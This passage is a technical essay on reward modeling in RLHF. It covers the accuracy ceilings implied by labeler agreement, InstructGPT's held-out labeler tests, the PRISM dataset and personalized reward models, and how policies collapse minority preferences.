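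The figures show that OpenAI could get consistent evaluations from people who hadn't taken its test, but they don't show that screening makes labelers disagree. The result weakens one argument for screening, although labelers can also agree on a response that sounds convincing but is wrong.

### The highest accuracy a single score can reach

How often labelers agree limits how accurately any reward model can predict their choices. If two labelers agree on a share $a$ of pairs, the best predictor that doesn't use the labeler's identity has an accuracy between $a$ and $(1+\sqrt{2a-1})/2$.

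To see why, start with a single pair. Let $p$ be the share of labelers who choose the more popular response, so $p$ is at least one-half. As with the two answers about the South African president, a reward model does best by favouring the popular response, which makes it right for a share $p$ of labelers. Two labelers agree if both choose the popular response or both choose the other one:

$$\text{agreement on the pair} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

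It helps to write this in terms of the margin $m = 2p - 1$, which is 0 when labelers are evenly split and 1 when they are unanimous. Then

$$\text{best accuracy on the pair} = \frac{1+m}{2}, \qquad \text{agreement on the pair} = \frac{1+m^2}{2}$$

The second formula also follows from the model that *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) uses to study disagreement in comparison data. In that model, two independent labels on a pair differ with probability $(1-m^2)/2$.

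Now average over all the pairs, with a bar for the average. Let $c$ be the ceiling, which is the highest accuracy a predictor could reach across all of them:

$$c = \frac{1+\overline{m}}{2}, \qquad a = \frac{1+\overline{m^2}}{2}, \qquad \text{so } \overline{m^2} = 2a - 1$$

The agreement rate fixes the average of $m^2$, but the ceiling depends on the average of $m$. Two facts connect them.

1. **Lower bound.** Every $m$ is between 0 and 1, and squaring such a number never makes it larger. The average of $m$ is therefore at least the average of $m^2$, which is $2a-1$. Putting $2a-1$ into the formula for $c$ gives $c \geq a$.
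2. **Upper bound.** The variance of $m$ is $\overline{m^2} - \overline{m}^2$, and a variance can't be negative. The average of $m$ is therefore at most $\sqrt{2a-1}$, which gives $c \leq (1+\sqrt{2a-1})/2$.

For InstructGPT's training labelers, $a$ is 0.726, so $2a-1$ is 0.452 and its square root is about 0.672. The ceiling is therefore between 72.6% and 83.6%. It would be at the low end if labelers were unanimous on 45.2% of pairs and evenly split on the rest.

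| Labelers | Agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, news summaries | 66.9% | 66.9% | 79.1% |
| InstructGPT, training labelers | 72.6% | 72.6% | 83.6% |
| InstructGPT, held-out labelers | 77.3% | 77.3% | 86.9% |

For pair accuracy, the agreement rate is the lowest value the ceiling can have, but researchers sometimes treat the agreement rate as the ceiling. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), a study of tweets in 13 languages, is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. The study corrects its agreement figures for chance, so the derivation doesn't test that hypothesis directly.

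The proof also relies on four assumptions, and InstructGPT's data may not satisfy all of them:

- **The same pairs.** The agreement rate and the accuracy must describe the same mix of pairs. InstructGPT's agreement rate had to come from the minority of comparisons with more than one labeler, which may have been easier or harder than the rest.
- **Independent choices.** Two labelers who discuss a pair before choosing will agree more often than $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which would make the ceiling look too high.
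- **No ties.** OpenAI encouraged labelers to mark responses of similar quality as tied, then dropped the ties when training the reward model. Counting a tie as a disagreement would lower $a$ and make the ceiling look too low.
- **No cycles.** A majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can match all three choices, so a reward model could fall short of the ceiling even with unlimited data.

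Under these assumptions, 72.4% could be almost the best possible result or about 11 points below it. If it is 11 points below, the reward models achieved only two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that a single score could have achieved. If the best possible result is the same for left-out labelers, the 69.6% for them is between 3 and 14 points below it.

A developer can estimate the ceiling more directly by collecting several labels for each item. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) divides each item's annotators into two groups, calculates the ceiling from one group's labels and tests the classifier on the other's. Under this method, a classifier that beats the ceiling is a warning of an error, such as test labels leaking into training, and not proof of superhuman performance. The ceiling applies only to the population that supplied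 the labels, so one calculated from OpenAI's contractors doesn't measure how predictable other people's choices are.

Collecting three labels per pair instead of two would not narrow the range if the developer looked only at how often labelers agreed. Two labels agree with probability $1-2p(1-p)$, and three with probability $1-3p(1-p)$. Both depend only on $p(1-p)$, so the third label adds precision but no information about how disagreement varies between pairs, which takes at least four labels per pair to measure.

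The ceiling also applies to questions of fact. Even a perfect answer key has only one response per pair, so it could match InstructGPT's training labelers at most 83.6% of the time. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that if annotators' correct answers are positively correlated, their average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average agreement, counting each annotator's agreement with themselves. For a large group with 72.6% agreement, the limit is about 85%. When a reward model and a labeler disagree about a fact, the labeler may be wrong.

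A model that is told who is choosing could exceed the accuracy ceiling, but only if people's disagreements last. Saravanan and colleagues show how to measure this by asking the same people to judge a pair again. Suppose two groups are both evenly split between A and B. In the first, everyone chooses at random each time, so people disagree with themselves as often as with each other. In the second, half always choose A and half always choose B, so they never disagree with themselves. Knowing who is choosing would raise accuracy from 50% to 100% in the second group but would not help in the first. InstructGPT's training labelers disagreed on 27.4% of comparisons, but without repeated judgments nobody can tell how much of that disagreement was lasting.

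### How an average can hide a minority

Lasting disagreement matters most when it is concentrated in a few people. Suppose a reward model predicts most people's choices with 72% accuracy. One-tenth of people have the same preferences as everyone else on most pairs but make the opposite choice on a fifth of them. On those pairs, the reward model is right for the minority only when it is wrong for the majority, which is 28% of the time. Its accuracy for the minority is

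$$0.8 \times 72\% + 0.2 \times 28\% = 63.2\%$$

The average accuracy over everyone is $0.9 \times 72\% + 0.1 \times 63.2\%$, or 71.1%. Accuracy for the minority has fallen by 8.8 points, but the average has fallen by only 0.9 points, equal to the margin of error that Ouyang and colleagues report for labelers left out of training.

| Share of pairs on which a tenth of people choose the opposite | Accuracy for them | Fall in the average |
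|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.6% | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 63.2% | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 50.0% | 2.2 points |
| 100% | 28.0% | 4.4 points |

In the third row, the reward model is no better than chance for one person in ten, yet the average is close to 70%. The table assumes that the reward model is equally accurate for the majority on every kind of pair, but it might do better or worse on contested topics.

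Even the 63.2% figure can be misleading about how well the reward model serves the minority. If the pairs on which the minority and majority differ are all about religion, the model predicts the minority's preferences correctly 72% of the time on other topics and 28% of the time on religion. Training a policy on the model's scores would then push responses about religion away from what the minority wants.

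The comparison between 69.6% and 72.4% might not reveal such a minority. If its members were spread evenly across the five groups, they would be in both the training groups and the left-out group, so they would lower both figures by the same amount and leave the difference unchanged. If one of a left-out group's eight labelers belonged to the minority and all eight judged equal numbers of pairs, the group's accuracy would fall by 1.1 points, which would be hard to see after averaging the five groups.

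Models seem to predict dissenters less accurately in practice. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tested models that predict each annotator's own labels instead of one label for everyone. The researchers expected the models to do worse on annotators with less training data, but found no statistically significant effect. Predictions were worse for annotators who disagreed more with the others. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the normalized squared error by more than 0.02 on average, which is more than 200 points of squared error on a scale with a range of 100. These were not reward models, but a reward model seems even more likely to have this problem, because it can't adjust its score to the person.

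Calculating a model's average score from pooled labels gives more weight to people who labeled more, so a model can do badly on someone who labeled little and still score well. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) therefore calculates a score for each annotator.

OpenAI probably had enough data to report the reward model's accuracy for each labeler, which would have shown whether the 2.8-point drop was spread across the labelers or came mostly from a few of them. If 40 people divided the training prompts equally, each ranked responses to about 830 prompts, with at least six pairs per prompt before OpenAI dropped ties. With 400 independent comparisons per labeler, the margin of error would be about 4.4 points, small enough to detect an 8.8-point fall. A real test would need more than 400 because comparisons from the same ranking are highly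 correlated.

### People hired, instructed or situated differently

Ouyang and colleagues called the preference test preliminary and wanted more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what a model should do. Most comparisons had only one label, and they acknowledged that collecting several could have helped them find cases where labelers disagreed and no single model was likely to suit everyone. They added that the average preference may be the wrong target. For text that mainly affects a minority group, for example, a developer might want to give more weight to labelers from that group.

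The InstructGPT researchers aimed to show that their method could align a model with a specific group of people for a specific application, and they did not claim that their labelers were the right group. The two tests fit that aim because they suggest that InstructGPT's improvements didn't depend on the quirks of a few individuals. The results would apply to the public only if the improvements also held for people who weren't recruited, instructed and employed as these labelers were.

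The most obvious limit of both tests is that their held-out labelers came from the same vendors as the training labelers, although those in the preference test did not take the screening test. If freelancers who find work through Upwork and Scale AI share a taste that other people don't, that taste would look like successful generalisation in both tests.

Instructions can have the same effect, and InstructGPT is a likely example. The finished model sometimes hedged too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it said there were too many unpredictable factors to be sure, then listed some possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about uncertainty.

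The cross-validation test could not have detected this problem, because the left-out labelers had the same instructions as the others. Suppose people would choose the hedged answer half the time without instructions and 80% of the time with them. A reward model that always favours hedging would then be 80% accurate for the left-out labelers but only 50% accurate for people who had never read the instructions. The more closely labelers follow their instructions, the higher a reward model will score on this kind of test, even if users want something else.

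Labelers are also in a different situation from users. They were paid to judge other people's requests without seeing where a response would appear, and the researchers acknowledge that labelers could guess wrong about what a user wanted. A student who asks for help with an essay may want a rough outline by tonight, while a labeler who sees only the prompt may prefer a polished draft. Adding labelers would not fix this if they all had to guess from the same prompt.

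A stronger test would keep the reward model fixed and change one condition at a time. Researchers could show the same pairs of responses to people hired through other channels, to people who hadn't seen OpenAI's instructions, and to the users who wrote the prompts, then report how accurately the model predicts each person's choices. The PRISM dataset, with participants from 75 countries, later let researchers test predictions on a much wider range of people.

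## PRISM: predicting the choices of unseen people from 75 countries

OpenAI tested InstructGPT's reward models on a few labelers at a time, all from one screened pool. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and linked every rating to the person who gave it. Other researchers have since trained reward models on feedback from some of these people and tested them on feedback from the rest.

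### Who took part and what they rated

Kirk and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour. They matched a UK sample and a US sample to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 country studies with quotas so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. The full sample is much broader than the labeler pools of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, but everyone worked in English, and it still leans white, Western and educated.

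Each participant filled in a survey and then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something that people around them disagree about. The participant wrote the opening message, and up to four of 21 models replied in 50 words or fewer. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software stored the rating as a number from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, and at each later turn the participant rated two responses from that model.

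PRISM gave its participants no instructions on what makes a response good, so shared instructions can't inflate a reward model's accuracy in predicting their choices, as they may have for InstructGPT.

In the survey, participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a model's alignment with their values matters, with an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. People's preferences also differed across groups of prompts that asked the same thing. In one such group, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists.

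### How the sample changes the winning model

Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to rank the 21 models, counting each pair of ratings as a contest between two models. When they repeated the ranking many times with 100 randomly drawn participants, the top spots shifted among about ten models. The ranking also varied with where people lived. Compared with its overall rank, PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement is probably chance, because the rankings from random groups of 100 also differed considerably. Zephyr-7B did well in conversations about controversies but not in open-ended ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

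A simulation then tested what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. Each group picked the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers calculated how well that model suited other people. Groups of 10 or 20 chose poor models more often than groups of 100. Groups of 100 US men tended to choose worse models for the US sample as a whole than representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white Americans chose slightly better models than representative groups for the sample as a whole but worse ones for its non-white members, a loss that the overall average would have hidden.

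No choice of sample could have pleased most people. If US participants saw the most popular model's response beside three others picked at random, they would choose it at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

These results concern finished models. They show that choosing different people can change which model wins, but they don't show how well a reward model trained on some people predicts the choices of others.

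### Testing a reward model on 278 new people

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) reports the closest recent counterpart to InstructGPT's cross-validation test. Raj converted the PRISM ratings into 26,876 pairs and split the participants who had given full demographic details into 1,113 for training and 278 for testing. Raj then trained a reward model from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Its pair accuracy on the 5,402 pairs from the 278 new people was 64.0% (95% confidence interval 62.7% to 65.3%).

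InstructGPT's reward models had reached 69.6% on left-out labelers, but the difference of 5.6 points doesn't mean that PRISM's reward model generalises less well. The tests differ in at least four ways:

- **Prompts.** InstructGPT's came from customers, who mostly wanted a task done. About two-thirds of PRISM's conversations were about values or controversies, where people disagree more.
- **Responses.** PRISM's were very short, and after the first turn both came from the same model, which makes them harder to tell apart. First-turn responses came from models of very different quality, which may make those pairs easier.
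- **Scoring.** InstructGPT's comparisons came from rankings, with ties removed. A slider gives two positions, and converting them into a choice can turn a small slip of the hand into a preference.
- **Noise.** Unlike InstructGPT's labelers, PRISM's participants had no training, guidelines or chat room, so their choices may have been less consistent.

Comparing drops in accuracy is more useful. InstructGPT's accuracy fell 2.8 points, from 72.4% for training labelers to 69.6% for unseen ones. Raj also reports 68.3% on a set of pairs from nearly all participants, 4.3 points higher than for unseen people. But this set includes people whose choices trained the reward model, and probably many of the same pairs, so some of the difference may come from memorised comparisons.

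Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *One Adapts to Any*. They trained an ordinary shared reward model on conversations from half of 1,287 PRISM participants, then tested it on other conversations by the same people and on conversations by the other half. Averaged over 20 random splits, its accuracy was 64.3% for the people in training and 64.2% for the new people.

The absence of a gap is less impressive than it looks, because each person in the training half supplied only about three conversations. That is too few for a shared model to learn any one person's particular preferences, whereas InstructGPT's labelers each ranked responses to hundreds of prompts. The shared model was wrong about a third of the time for both halves. Still, it did learn something that new people had in common with the training group. An existing reward model that Cai and colleagues built on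 scored only 60.1% for the new people, and training on other PRISM participants' choices added about four points.

### Correcting for how each person uses the slider

One participant may give a decent response 80 and another may give it 55. One may use the whole slider while another stays near the middle. Raj's method corrects for these habits without retraining the reward model. It predicts person $j$'s rating $s$ from the shared reward $r$ with a straight line:

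$$s = \alpha_j r + \beta_j + \text{error}$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ is how many slider points the person adds for each extra unit of reward. The offset $\beta_j$ sets how generously they score overall. Fitting the line takes four steps.

1. The reward model scores every response that the person has rated.
2. A standard regression finds the slope and offset that best fit those ratings.
3. The method estimates how uncertain each value is. With six ratings, one odd rating can shift the line a long way.
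4. It pulls each value toward the group average, and pulls harder when the value is more uncertain.

For the offset, the last step is

$$\hat\beta_j = \omega_j\,\beta_j^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_j)\,\beta^{\text{group}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is how much true offsets vary between people, and $V_j$ is the uncertainty in this person's own estimate. Raj's estimate of $\tau^2$ for the offset is 115.7. Single ratings scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 23.5 points, so $V_j$ is about $23.5^2/n$ for someone with $n$ ratings. With six ratings, $\omega_j$ is 0.56, so if the group's offset is 60 and the person's own ratings suggest 80, the combined estimate is about 71. With 48 ratings, $\omega_j$ is 0.91 and the combined estimate is about 78.

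On ratings left out of the fit, the correction reduced the typical error from 25.5 slider points to 23.3, or by 8.6%, compared with using one line for everyone. Correcting only the offset reduced it by 7.5%, and that gain remained when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they held no information about the responses. Most of the improvement therefore comes from knowing how generously a person rates, not what they like. With three ratings from a new person, the method did worse than the group's line, and with five or more it did better.

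Pair accuracy doesn't change at all, and a line of algebra shows why. For two responses with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the difference between the corrected scores is

$$(\alpha_j r_1+\beta_j)-(\alpha_j r_2+\beta_j)=\alpha_j(r_1-r_2)$$

The offset cancels in the difference between two predicted ratings, and a positive slope can't change that difference's sign. For example, if two responses have rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, a generous person with a slope of 4 and an offset of 80 gets predicted ratings of 86 and 82, and a stricter person with a slope of 10 and an offset of 50 gets 65 and 55. The first response has the higher predicted rating for both people. Only a negative slope could reverse the order. One of the 1,394 people had a negative slope, barely below zero, and the measured pair accuracy was the same to four decimal places.

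The correction can still matter in training because algorithms such as PPO use the size of rewards as well as their order. But it can't represent someone who prefers the response that most people like less.

### What personal traits explain

Raj also checked whether knowing a person's background could replace fitting a line for each person. He compared the fitted slopes and offsets with six traits: age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After a correction for the number of tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained significant. It was small, with gender accounting for 1.8% of the variation in offsets ($\eta^2 = 0.018$).

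Raj tested how people use the slider, so the result doesn't show that background has little effect on preferences. Two groups could have identical slopes and offsets and still choose opposite responses about abortion. The surviving link between gender and offset means only that one gender rated slightly more generously, and that difference cancels when one person's ratings of two responses are compared. The result does support Raj's narrower claim that a developer can't correct for rating habits by sorting people into demographic groups.

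In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about a PRISM participant helps OpenAI's o3 predict which response that person preferred, using a 15% sample of the data. Without any information about the person, o3 was right 62.4% of the time. Adding age, gender, education, religion, location and other basic facts raised this to 63.3%. The person's own written instructions for how an AI should behave raised it to 64.2%. The differences are small for a sample of this size, but they suggest that people's stated wishes are at least as useful as their demographics for predicting their choices.

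### Adapting to a new person from a few choices

Training a separate reward model for each person would avoid the limit on pair accuracy, but no one supplies enough comparisons to train one. Two recent methods therefore learn what other people's choices have in common, then adapt to a new person using a few of that person's choices.

Cai and colleagues call their method Meta Reward Modeling. It models each person's reward as a weighted mix of two basic reward functions, with only the weights differing between people. If one function scored detailed responses higher and the other scored brief ones higher, changing the weights could reverse which response wins, unlike changing a slope or an offset. Training simulates adapting to a new person. The method adjusts a shared set of starting weights using a tenth of one participant's training data, then measures the error on the rest. It then changes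 the starting weights and the basic functions so that the next adjustment will work better. Participants with larger errors count for more.

For the half of PRISM's participants left out of training, accuracy rose from 64.2% with the shared model to 65.2%. Only one of five rival methods for personalising reward models beat the shared model for new people, and its 0.3-point gain was well within the variation between splits.

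Zhang and colleagues' P-GenRM is a language model that writes out its reasoning. It reads three of a person's past choices, describes what the person seems to want in the current conversation, turns the description into weighted criteria, and scores each response against them. It can also repeat this 16 times, add eight assessments based on the choices of similar people, and average the scores.

The team used filtered versions of PRISM and Chatbot Arena from *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025). Chatbot Arena is a site where visitors chat with two anonymous models and choose the better one. The filtering kept data that seemed hard to predict and suitable for personalisation. For PRISM, it also dropped pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10%.

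| Method and data | People tested | Shared model | Adapted model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, PRISM | About 640, all new | 64.2% | 65.2% | 1.0 points |
| Cai and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 20, all new | 68.2% | 69.8% | 1.6 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, PRISM | 720 | 63.3% | 65.3% | 2.0 points |
| The same, with 24 assessments | 720 | 63.3% | 68.1% | 4.8 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 131 | 67.2% | 72.7% | 5.5 points |
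| The same, with 24 assessments | 131 | 67.2% | 75.9% | 8.7 points |

The new people in the Reddit test each gave 50 comparisons for the adjustment, many more than PRISM offers, which may explain the larger gain. P-GenRM's gains are harder to interpret because it differs from the shared model in more than its use of information about the person. It also reasons at length before scoring, which might help predict anyone's choices. But using the person's history clearly matters. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose from 59.8% with one past choice to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three. On PRISM, P-GenRM's accuracy fell to 57.7% when it used only the histories of similar people.

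Zhang and colleagues tested adaptation to new users separately, on questions from Stack Exchange. P-GenRM ranked six language models by the quality of their answers, and the team compared its rankings with those of three AI judges. The average correlation was 0.638, against 0.619 for a much larger language model without the method. That difference amounts to two adjacent models trading places in the ranking for one of the three topics tested. This is weak evidence of how well the method adapts to new users, and the test didn't include any choices made by those users.

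Cai and colleagues also examined the tenth of new participants for whom their method was least accurate. It predicted these people's choices correctly only about 38% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The researchers take such people to have unusual preferences, but chance could produce a similar figure. Raj's version of PRISM has about 19 pairs per person, so half of a person's data would be about ten pairs. If the reward model were right 65% of the time for everyone, and each person had ten independent test pairs, the tenth with the lowest accuracy would still average about 37%. With 20 pairs each, they would average 46%. To identify people whose choices the model really predicts badly, researchers would need to check whether the same people have the lowest accuracy on a second set of pairs.

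### When the person's criteria are known

A reward model may fail because it lacks information about what the person wants, or because it can't use that information. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes these two causes. The test uses 2,830 questions from Stack Exchange, each with a list of points the asker wanted covered. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, wrote two answers to each question, one that covered these points and one that avoided them. Human annotators checked that both were good answers in general.

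Without the asker's profile or criteria, the best reward models were right about 70% to 75% of the time. Gemini-3-Flash did best, at 72% to 76% depending on the topic. With both the profile and the criteria, it was right 98% to 99% of the time. Adding the person's past questions directly to the prompt lowered accuracy for most reward models. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above its original level, when a second model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria.

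The scores without a profile are well above 50% partly because some personal criteria are also common sense. In one example, the asker wanted advice on talking to a supervisor, which most readers would have found helpful. The rejected answers were also slightly less helpful overall, with average ratings of about 4.4 out of 5, compared with 4.9 for the chosen answers.

Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences that can't be inferred from the answers. That is true of their benchmark, but it would be a mistake to expect the same gain on PRISM. The criteria define which answer is correct, and the same model that wrote the answers also judged them, so the design nearly guarantees a score near 100%. No asker chose between the two answers. A real person might ask for practical steps and then prefer the warmer answer, or change their mind the next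 day. Many of the criteria also describe what someone needed from one question, which is closer to missing context than to a lasting difference in values. The benchmark does show that current models can apply a person's criteria once they are given them, but the difficulty is in finding out what those criteria are.

### Personal difference or noise

On PRISM, a shared reward model wrongly predicts about 36% of new people's choices. A larger model would probably not help much, since Zhang and colleagues' shared model scored 63.3% with 8 billion parameters and 63.4% with 70 billion. Most of the error therefore probably comes from differences in what people want or from noise in their ratings, although more training data might still reduce it.

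Using information about the person has raised accuracy on PRISM by between one and five points, and some of that gain may be due to P-GenRM's longer reasoning. Personal differences may account for much more of the error, since three past choices can't reveal everything about someone. But noise could also explain a large share. If a participant's ratings of the same response varied from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of 10 slider points, even a predictor given their exact average rating of each response would get many pairs wrong.

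| True difference between two responses | Chance that the recorded ratings are in the right order |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 64% |
| 10 points | 76% |
| 20 points | 92% |
| 30 points | 98% |

If most pairs were as close as those in the first row, 64% would be near the highest accuracy possible. Removing close pairs should then raise accuracy, but the shared model scored only 63.3% on the version of PRISM without them. This is some evidence against noise as the main explanation, but the filter also selected data on which a shared model was likely to do poorly.

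The missing measurement is how often a person makes the same choice when judging the same pair twice. The 44 inconsistent cases that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM don't show how common inconsistency is. With a proper sample of repeats, the bounds derived earlier for two labelers would apply to one person judging twice, provided that the person doesn't remember the first answer. If people repeated their choice 65% of the time, the maximum accuracy of a reward model given all lasting information about them would be between 65% and 77%, and the shared model's 64% might already be close to that limit. If they repeated it 90% of the time, the limit would be between 90% and 95%, and at least 26 of the shared model's 36 points of error would be avoidable in principle.

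Working out how much of that avoidable error comes from personal differences and how much from the shared model's mistakes would also require different people to judge the same pairs. PRISM can't provide these judgments because its participants wrote their own prompts and so rarely saw the same responses.

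## What a reward model does when people disagree

Unlike PRISM, some datasets record several people's judgments of the same pair of responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two of them in *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, four labelers compared each of about 10,000 pairs and either called a tie or marked their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five labelers scored the responses in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

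A pair of responses counted as contested if labelers disagreed about which was better, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were contested. Earlier releases of both datasets had merged the labelers' answers, and HelpSteer2's had also left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so developers who downloaded them could not see how often labelers disagreed.

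### Why labelers disagreed

The researchers read samples of contested pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten types. One pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
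| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that some labelers missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and a reasonable person could prefer either. Because errors explain only a minority of disagreements, the researchers conclude that most are not noise.

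The evidence for that conclusion is reasonable but indirect. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the pairs, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only about 0.6 out of 1. A difference in length also doesn't prove that a labeler has a lasting preference for short answers, since some labelers contradict themselves when they judge the same thing twice. Most of the disputes were about length and layout, and values were at stake mainly in the refusals.

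### Scores for contested pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on 500 pairs left out of training. Some models learned from the majority's choice on each pair, and others from every labeler's choice.

A reward model that reflected disagreement among labelers would score the two responses in a contested pair closer together. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's averaged scores, scored sharply contested pairs more like pairs with an agreed winner than like ties. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points when labelers agreed on which was better, 1.34 when labelers had significant preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most labelers called the pair a tie.

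The researchers also tested whether the size of the gap could be used to find contested pairs. For the Bradley-Terry models, a randomly chosen contested pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair between 44% and 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Training on every labeler's choice did not help.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem. On MultiPref, an AI judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that labelers disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. When labelers disagreed about whether the model should comply or refuse, the judge chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

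Later work partly qualifies these results. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, found that reward models trained on the share of labelers who chose each response give smaller gaps between the two responses' scores than models trained on majority choices. But smaller gaps overall don't identify the pairs labelers disagree on. In the earlier MultiPref experiment, training on every choice also lowered the average predicted probability on pairs labelers agreed on, from 79% to 67%.

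### From a 60/40 split to a 98% policy

Suppose a reward model did capture a split exactly. If 60% of labelers prefer response A and 40% prefer B, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. What the policy does with that gap depends on the penalty for departing from the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write the penalised goal introduced earlier as an average over the policy's responses:

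$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rearrange the formula to get $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$ and put that into the goal, which becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy affects only the second term, and that term is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

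For two responses, $Z$ cancels, which leaves the rule for the odds given earlier:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With even starting odds and $\beta=0.1$, the odds of the majority's answer become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives that answer about 98% of the time.

| Labelers' split | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.05$ |
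|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 90/10 | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The policy reproduces the split only if $\beta=1$ and the starting model gives A and B equally often. If the starting model gives B nine times as often as A, then at $\beta=1$ the policy gives A 14% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore describe the starting model as a source of bias. They use the term "preference collapse" for the near-disappearance of the minority's answer, and they stress that it can happen even when the reward model is perfectly accurate.

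Whether this is a fault depends on what the answer is for. If the policy gives A with probability $p$ and doesn't know who is asking, the share of users who get the answer they prefer is $0.6p+0.4(1-p)$. That share is 52% when the policy copies the 60/40 split and almost 60% when it nearly always gives A. Copying the split pleases fewer people, and if B is false, it misleads users 40% of the time. But if the policy nearly always gives the majority's answer, the same 40% of people may miss out on their preferred answer on many prompts. Sometimes the user needs the proportions themselves, as in Xiao and colleagues' example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish.

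### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

With more than two responses, the majority's favourite doesn't always get the highest score. According to a theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning*, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, which here is the average share of people who choose a response over each of the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score.

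The reason lies in the training loss. At the best fit, a small change in one response's score can't lower the loss any further, which requires

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b) = \sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

for every response $a$, where $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who choose $a$ over $b$. The model's predicted wins for each response must match its actual wins. Adding one-half to both sides, for a comparison of $a$ with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of $r_a$ for every response. A response that wins more on average must then have a higher score.

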